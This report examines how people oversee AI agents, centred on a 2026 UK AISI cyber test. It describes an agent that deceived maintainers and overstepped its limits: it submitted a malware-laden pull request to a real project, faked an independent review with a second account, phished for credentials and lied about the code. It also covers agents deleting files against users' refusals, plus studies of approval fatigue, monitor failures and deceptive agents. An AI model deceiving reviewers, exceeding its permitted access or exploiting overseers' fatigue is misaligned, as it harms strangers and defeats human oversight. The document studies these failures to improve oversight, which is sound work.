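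Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for the release of the attack's details and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. Those documents could show who learned of the message board in May and June, which OpenAI's own report does not. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, so other companies have reason to study how OpenAI's staff misread the warning signs.

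The new rules depend on employees being willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the dispute could make other employees more hesitant to stop a test.

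## A malicious code change that a human reviewer refused

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble and misjudged them. In the same month, July 2026, agents also attacked outsiders during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. People outside the test stopped the most serious attack, in which an agent proposed malicious code to a real software project and used a false identity to vouch for it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, refused the code. AISI learned what its agents were doing only on the fourth day.

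### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The agents were working on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

These totals are a poor way to compare the models because most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also warns that the figures of 17 and 2 are counts, not rates. Comparing the share of runs in which each model went outside the test is more informative. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), though AISI has not established that it tested them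 under matching conditions. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

### A real project mistaken for part of the test

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the agent searched the internet for terms from the range's fictional setting, and coincidental matches led it to two developers and a project with no connection to AISI. The agent concluded that a computer inside the range would automatically install new versions of this project's software. It expected to gain control of that computer by getting malicious code into the next version.

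The agent was honestly mistaken about the connection, but attacking someone else's software without permission was not an honest mistake, even if people disagree about whether deception in pursuit of an assigned goal is wrong.

The agent then opened a pull request that fixed a bug and contained hidden malware. The fix gave the maintainer a good reason to accept the change.

### Who caught the malware

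AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters story, gives much of the credit to Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas who publicly warned the maintainer. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduces parts of AISI's technical report, quotes the warning as "This PR should not be merged, it contains malware!" The maintainer eventually closed the pull request and confirmed that it contained malware.

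Demir's warning therefore best explains why the maintainer became suspicious. It is unclear whether the maintainer already had doubts or would have found the hidden code without it.

The accounts differ on what alerted Demir. Gooding reports that he recognised malicious instructions in a related bug report, tested the code and then warned the maintainer. SC Media reports that he found the bug report while already investigating the pull request, and ran the code after the argument had begun. In both accounts, he ran the code in an isolated environment instead of relying on its description. This check was similar to the price test that Moonwell lacked.

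The container, a sealed-off environment, also protected him. His test briefly let the agent run commands inside it, but the agent did not get out or obtain any credentials. On an ordinary laptop, the same test could have given the agent access to his files and passwords.

### Pressure on the reviewers

The agent told Demir that its change did not download or execute anything, rewrote the change's history to remove the evidence, and later claimed that the malware was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found no malware, and thanked that account from the first one for its "independent verification". In the summary of the agent's reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

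Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code and using Claude to help evaluate it.

At Moonwell, extra reviews added little because they shared a blind spot. Here the extra review was misleading, because the agent that wrote the malware also wrote the review. A maintainer who counted opinions would have found two in favour of the change and one against. Gooding points out that agents can fabricate the signals maintainers use to judge a contribution, including a contributor's history and comments from the community. A test that runs the code in isolation is harder to manipulate, although malware can be written to stay inactive during it.

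The agent also privately sent five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened them. According to SC Media, the agent also used some of its emails to try to steal login details so that it could approve the change itself.

In an earlier case described by Anthropic, an agent built on OpenClaw tried to reverse a maintainer's rejection of its change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, by publishing a personal attack on him. The AISI agent was instead trying to prevent a rejection. The pressure failed in both of these known cases, but they reveal little about how often it succeeds, because a maintainer who gives in may never learn that there was anything to report.

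### What the institute saw, and when

The behaviour began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that AISI disabled access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day.

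AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's on July 19. But an even faster response could have saved AISI at most an hour, while earlier detection could have saved about three days.

Demir could see a public discussion and some code, whereas AISI's records included the agent's commands and its plan to fake an independent review. Nobody was checking those records as the agent worked, so the problem was a lack of review rather than a reviewer's mistake. As at OpenAI, people could not have kept up without software. AISI's later investigation covered 212,840 messages, which would take almost 600 hours to read at ten seconds each.

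Luck probably played a part in the detection too. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. AISI allowed its agents to use the internet, so ordinary visits to GitHub might not have set off an alert, whatever the agent posted there. AISI has since searched for similar behaviour that it missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts by the time of the disclosure.

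### Why the agents went outside the test

AISI names several contributing causes, most of them its own decisions:

- It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
- It disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as OpenAI had done in its own test.
- It did not tell the agents what they must not do online.
- It had no live monitoring that could block an action.

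AISI was testing an older range and a harder new one, and also mistakenly gave some agents on the new range the prompt for the old one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt wrongly ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agents believed they had no permitted way to succeed. The trouble at OpenAI had also started with an impossible task, and AISI suspects that such tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some of AISI's agents went outside the test even with correct instructions.

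Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her point explains the agent's malware better than its choice of victim, because AISI had asked it to hack a simulated network. Although the permissive setup made the attacks possible, agents stayed within the test in 112 of the 122 runs.

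Others put more weight on the lack of monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

Clearer instructions would be the easiest remedy but, as at PocketOS, they cannot block a command. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Tighter network controls would help prevent harm but make the test somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker could use the whole internet.

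### If the maintainer had accepted the change

According to The Hacker News, the malware would have compromised anyone developing the project's code, and then anyone who downloaded the installers for the new version. It is unclear how many people would have been affected. None of their computers belonged to the range, so the agent would have harmed strangers without getting closer to its goal.

AISI would probably still have received the Tor alert on July 28 and could have warned the maintainer that day. Removing the code from the project would have protected new users, but not people who had already installed it. They would have needed to hear about the problem, clean their computers and change their passwords. Other agents might have used the access in the meantime. In a separate run, an agent left a GitHub credential publicly visible, and agents in other runs found it and took control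 of the account.

In another test, run by Anthropic, Mythos 5 had no reviewer to stop it and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to Gooding, the package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. The damage was limited, but a malicious update to a popular program could reach far more people because its users already trust it.

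### How narrow the margin was

AISI judges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. This seems right for the pull request, because the clearest warning came from a volunteer who had no duty to look at it and who then began to doubt himself.

There is some evidence that human review can stop an agent's malicious code. The agent tried three versions of its malware over many hours, and the maintainer accepted none of them. Technical barriers also worked elsewhere in the incident, without human vigilance. In another run, an agent's code ran inside at least 53 containers that GitHub uses for automatic software updates, and AISI found no sign that it escaped.

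Even good reviewers would be a weak defence against an agent that approached many projects. Suppose each project decides independently and has a 95% chance of refusing a malicious change. An agent that tried 50 projects would have about a 92% chance of getting the change accepted at least once. The real refusal rate is unknown, and one refusal is not enough to estimate it.

### What the agent understood

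AISI cautions that it observed a few events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. iTnews reports that invited customers also receive Mythos 5 without the safety filters of Anthropic's generally available model, so the lack of filters in testing is less reassuring than it may seem.

In August, AISI also could not tell when the agent knew that its targets were real. Its reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the test. To study this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation with simulated targets (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,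 that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

These experiments are limited because their targets really were simulated, and a model might have detected that even if the reasons it gave were bad. But the behaviour in July involved real people, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model continued its attack even after being told this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model failed to act as its developers intended. Constantin adds that when Anthropic replayed the situation with its newer models, they began the same attack far less often.

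The invalid justifications could also mislead a supervisor. Someone who reads in an agent's reasoning that a maintainer is fictional may close the alert, much as OpenAI's responders let their test continue in June. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

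## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors

A single case, such as the maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code, is weak evidence of how often reviewers succeed. Researchers can rarely calculate a miss rate from records of real incidents either, because errors that nobody notices aren't recorded. They therefore plant errors themselves, so that they know the total. In the three 2026 experiments closest to everyday use of agents, people missed more of the planted errors than they caught.

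### Programs that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

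Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have helped somewhat more, since they rated their thoroughness at 4.1 on average for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for the others.

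Most of them had checked something. In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could easily miss this, and so would a test with a cancelled charge. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the program would give $50. The researchers traced what each participant did before handing in a defective program:

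| What the participant did | Defects left in the program |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Telling these people to "check more carefully" might only have led them to rerun the same example more times. They needed to ask which requirement the program was most likely to break and try a case that would reveal the failure. The last row contains failed repairs rather than failed reviews. Without it, the miss rate is 39 in 71, or 55%.

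Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the program, so the difference in review time alone was smaller.

Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three programs performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful, but people may lose it quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint that one success can restore misplaced trust.

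The 39% is also an average over six defects. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors, but only 8% of the errors in a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Different defects could have produced a much higher or lower average.

### Agents that deceive their users

The coding agent in that study made mistakes but didn't work against anyone. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker takes control of an agent that someone trusts. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three everyday or professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The agent was compromised in every task. For example, a trip-planning agent inflated one company's price to steer the user towards another, and an email agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence.

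The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work and asked afterwards whether participants had noticed anything unusual. They also compared three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

These figures overstate how many people noticed the attacks, because they include those who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% of participants who saw the opening notice could correctly describe the attack, compared with 17.2% of those who received alerts. Participants rated errors in a medical report as the most serious, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it.

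The alerts helped most when users could easily check the output. When alerts replaced the opening notice, detection rose from about 10% to 50% in a web search task, but only from about 9% to 15% in the email task, where users had to look through more material. Some people found the warnings reassuring, including one who missed the attack the alert was meant to expose but said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such alerts also depend on software that has already flagged the output as suspicious, and that software could often block the action itself.

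According to the paper's text, about 100 people saw each of the three warnings, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. This discrepancy makes the comparison between warnings less reliable, though even in the group with the best result, three-quarters of people noticed nothing.

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) used a detective game at an Italian science festival to test whether people do better when they know that an agent is lying. The player questioned two AI agents about a fictional crime, such as a hacked email account. One agent had instructions to tell the truth and the other had permission to deceive. The player could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

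Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, when guessing would give 50%. Their true success rate probably lies between about 52% and 61%, so they did slightly better than chance. Asking more questions didn't help, as players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused an agent outright did worse than the others, at 50.6% against 60.2%, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

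Most players apparently missed that the deceptive agent hedged more and answered with questions of its own three times as often. A simple statistical program that looked only at such features and answer length identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time. Just choosing the agent that used fewer words was correct 60.8% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, since the program had learned from hundreds of games with known answers, while the players learned the truth only after their game was over.

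Training supervisors to look for hedging would be risky. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and a newer one may lie in a different style. An honest agent should also hedge when it is unsure. The players' main handicap was that they could ask an agent where it was at the time of the crime but had no server log or other record to check its answer against. A supervisor at work often has a log, and should be able to do better than 56.6% by relying on it instead of the conversation.

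### How often people approve, and why

Approval requests give a supervisor a simpler job, which is to allow or refuse one action. People nearly always allow it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accept 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

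A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to say no to an agent when they have something they can judge. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

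In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), a miss rate of 86.4%.

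Testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue may not fully explain it. Testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been faster and less careful from the beginning, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

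The experiment was part of Anthropic's case for auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having them review those commands would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers had no stake in the code and so had little reason to read closely, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. The company made auto mode the default on several of its plans that month on the basis of the experiment.

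Auto mode did worse in Anthropic's own earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. People may not keep up such careful checking after the first hour. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

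Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, as in "YOLO mode", where an agent acts without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. These two groups add up to 111, so six reports must be in both.

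Many attentive users would have been unable to judge the requests in the second group. In one, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval request showed a dense line of code that tested whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both words. A short command can be just as hard to judge. The routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains, and the request doesn't show them.

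These problems make each other worse. A person who has answered fifty requests without learning anything from them has good reason to expect the same of the next one, and turning the prompts off only formalizes a habit of approving requests without checking them.

### When asking more often makes review less safe

If every request uses up some attention, a company could make its agents less safe by asking for approval too often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a mathematical model of this. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them. It depends on n, the number of requests they have received so far:

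r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they tire. Up to that point they catch every dangerous action. Each further request lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is certain to stop a dangerous action at the 25th request, but has a 60% chance at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

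Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and 10 of them are dangerous. The company can set the software to send the reviewer the 20 riskiest-looking actions, the riskiest 50, or all 100. Suppose also that the software is decent at spotting danger, so that the first 20 include five dangerous actions and the first 50 include eight, spread evenly through the day. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives these averages:

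| Requests sent | Dangerous actions among them | Stopped by the reviewer | Dangerous actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

With 20 requests, the reviewer is alert but sees only five of the ten dangerous actions. With 100, they see all ten but fail to stop 4.4 of them because they are tired. The middle setting is the safest, although it lets two dangerous actions through without review.

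This result depends on how well the software sorts actions. If it chose 50 at random, they would include only about five of the ten dangerous ones, and 5.7 of the ten would take effect. That is worse than asking about everything, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. Asking less often therefore helps only if the dropped requests are mostly harmless.

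Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the software asked the reviewer about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it asked about 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

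No human reviewers took part. Turan chose the shape of the curve and says that the result follows from that choice. The assumption that reviewers start out perfect looks far too generous, given that Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The formula also leaves out rest, so reviewers never recover during breaks. The testers' results do support the direction of the curve, which is the part the argument relies on.

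Miss rates are also hard to measure because reviewers may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. If real supervisors differ as much, some apparent inattention will be disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

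### Whether better approval screens help

A company can also try to design approval requests that help people catch more errors. Hossain and colleagues compared their four prompt designs by having 20 volunteers use each one to answer 12 approval requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers using the most elaborate design read, for example, that an attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".

| Prompt design | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
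|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The statement of consequences cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the short description, a difference unlikely to be chance even with only 20 people per design. But most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, which the full log also did. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 percentage points compared with the full log, after statistical adjustment. That estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

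The experiment is good evidence for showing reviewers more than a command, but weaker evidence for summarising the consequences. The summary seemed to save people time compared with the log, but it made no difference in the hardest cases, where the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design. The copied refund records at the online shop would have been one of these cases.

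Better prompts also take longer to review. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description, and volunteers found the fuller designs more demanding. If a company improves its prompts but sends just as many, fatigue could cancel part of the gain, so it makes more sense to send fewer requests and explain them better.

The volunteers could rely on the summaries because the researchers had made sure they were correct. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequences, and a confidently worded but wrong summary might be worse than none. The researchers tested such software separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. When they let it block actions with no person involved, the share of attacks in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43% to 5%, a bigger improvement than any of the screens achieved. However,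 the software must be given the user's restrictions, and at the online shop nobody had written down that bank details must stay where they were.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the review to the end. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files the agent altered. During the work, YoloFS asks the user only about access to sensitive files. The user then judges what happened instead of guessing what a command will do. The agent can inspect the effects too, and in 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid it themselves. This works well for files on a computer, but holding back an email or a bank payment in the same way would delay the work.

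### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Fatigue within a session should wear off with rest, but Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that people who hand their work to agents for months or years will lose the knowledge they need to check it. New employees might never acquire that knowledge. An engineer who has never designed access rules will struggle to see what is wrong with an agent's version, even when alert.

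One person Dissanayake's team interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other tasks that suggests a similar effect, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. But writing an essay is very different from reviewing a database command, and they present their paper as a position paper, not an empirical study.

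There is little direct evidence from agents, and it is mixed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse than the others at fixing silent defects. If heavy use quickly destroyed the ability to review, the experiment might have shown some sign of it, but with 36 people and a self-reported measure of experience, it could easily have missed a modest effect. To find out whether heavy use weakens that ability, researchers would need to follow the same supervisors for a year or more and test them with planted errors during that time.

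Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the loss could reinforce itself. AI companies often train models on people's feedback. If tired or unskilled reviewers approve poor work and a company treats their approval as a sign of quality, the next model may learn to produce more poor work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating the people who supervise agents, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. These sensible ideas come from older research on automation, but nobody has yet shown how much they reduce the share of agent errors that supervisors miss.

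### Whether security professionals would do better

The participants in all these experiments were volunteers, festival visitors and paid testers, so the results may not hold in real workplaces. A security engineer protecting a company's real database has more training, knows the system and may lose their job over a mistake. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

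Skill does seem to help. In that experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend is unsurprising, since people who know programming well have a better idea of which cases to test.

Li and colleagues found no such advantage. With the opening notice, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of the attacks, while other participants noticed 9.6%. The gaps were similar with the other warnings. The researchers call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and overlook how it was produced. The paradox is doubtful, because gaps of three or four points in groups this size could be due to chance. But the result suggests that general technical knowledge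 isn't enough for people to notice these attacks.

These participants worked in IT or wrote code, and none of the experiments tested security specialists. Specialists might well have done better, since their work requires distrust and the participants who noticed attacks had started out trusting AI somewhat less.

Interviews with professionals give less reason for optimism. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct, which is how participants in the laboratory missed silent defects. The developers also did things that a short experiment leaves out, such as taking precautions before the agent started. OpenAI's responders were professionals with a real alert, and they let the test continue. The 97% approval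 rate also comes from people doing their own work, though it doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

Professionals also work under conditions that make errors harder to catch. The experiments differ greatly in how much reason they gave people to be suspicious:

| Experiment | How common the planted errors were | What people had reason to expect | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Half of the requests | Their task was to judge requests | 45% to 76% |
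| Dissanayake and colleagues | A third of the programs had silent defects | The automatic checks were incomplete | 39% |
| Anthropic | One request per session | An ordinary coding study | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Every task | Ordinary tasks, with a warning about risks | 9% to 25% |

People did best when judging requests was their whole job, though the tasks were too different for a strict comparison. They did badly when they were trying to get something else done, even in Li's study, where every task contained an attack. An engineer who approves an agent's commands while working on a deadline is more like the participants in the last two rows. Dangerous commands are probably also much rarer in a normal week than in any of these experiments, so the engineer has even less reason to expect one.

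A company therefore can't assume that its own engineers miss 86% of dangerous commands, or that they miss few because they are professionals. To measure the rate, it could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally display a dangerous command in place of a harmless one, with no effect if someone approves it. A few hundred of these tests, spread over ordinary working days, would give the company a miss rate for its own staff on its own systems. It would have to tell employees in advance that such tests happen, which might make them read more carefully.

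## What collections of incidents show and what they leave out

Unlike experiments with planted errors, collections of incidents describe damage that really happened. But they include only errors that someone noticed and reported, so they can show how agents fail but not how often supervisors miss the failures.

### Four collections from 2026

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 types of public source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports. The researchers found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. They required each record to have a source they could open and a supporting quotation. The registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone only showed that an attack or failure was possible. Realised harm accounts for 184 records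 (38%). In 36 records, a person acted on an AI's output, as at Meta, and 31 of those led to harm.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that rebuilds reported incidents in simulation to test what caused them. The project's catalogue holds 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases, and another 10 cases involved data disclosure. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72.

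The other two collections come from GitHub, where users of coding tools publicly report problems as "issues". *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) looked for unintended harm during ordinary work. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) studied far fewer cases in more depth, reconstructing what each user had expected and how they tried to regain control.

| Collection | Source of the records | What qualifies | Size |
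|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 types of public source, 2022 to 2026 | An agent-related event or demonstrated weakness, with a supporting quotation | 487 records, 184 with realised harm |
| Wang and colleagues | Public reports, January 2025 to October 2026 | A confirmed incident that an agent's own choice caused | 199 incidents, 72 with harm in the wild |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 GitHub issues | A confirmed safety failure during normal use | 547 failures, 326 rated high or critical |
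| Yan | 1,161 GitHub issues, ranked by a script | A consequential action or failed control that broke a user's expectation | 30 episodes |

The collections overlap, so adding these counts together would count some incidents more than once. The Replit deletion, for example, is in both of the first two. The number of victims per record also varies, from one to thousands.

The underlying reports often contain factual errors. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports conflicted with their sources. One headline had attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error. This appears to be the same deletion that Tom's Hardware attributed to an unsupervised agent.

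### Whether approval prevented harm

Kumar and colleagues also recorded how independently the AI acted. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 8% of those that required a person's approval involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those with a fully autonomous agent. It is tempting to conclude that approval prevents most harm, but the difference largely disappears when researchers' findings are separated from other events:

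| Type of record | Harm where a person had to approve | Harm where the agent was fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures outside research | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Researchers' demonstrations rarely cause harm, however independent the agent is, and they make up nearly all the records involving human approval. Almost every record from outside research involves harm, presumably because the harm prompted someone to report it.

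That leaves two real-world cases with an approver. There may be so few because approval works well, because people seldom use it, or because reports don't mention it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't mention whether any safeguard worked, and Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". When an engineer refuses a dangerous command, there is no incident to report.

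ROGUE-AI tests this more directly with simulations, in which five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs. In some simulations the agent had to get a simulated user's confirmation, and none of the 135 runs with this safeguard caused harm. But the simulated user approved only what the task called for and never got tired, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The result is therefore better evidence of what a perfect approver could achieve than of what a real one does. One OpenAI model also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any safeguard (94 of 234).

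The GitHub reports also include cases in which people made a sound decision that the software did not carry out. Reading approval requests more carefully would not have helped them. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who refused an agent's proposed change to a filter for offensive usernames, but the agent deleted the code anyway. One user in Yan's study had set 14 rules forbidding dangerous commands, and the tool listed all of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the project twice. Another told an agent, in ambiguous wording, to show which old files it would delete before deleting them, and lost thousands of current notes.

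### Who noticed, and when

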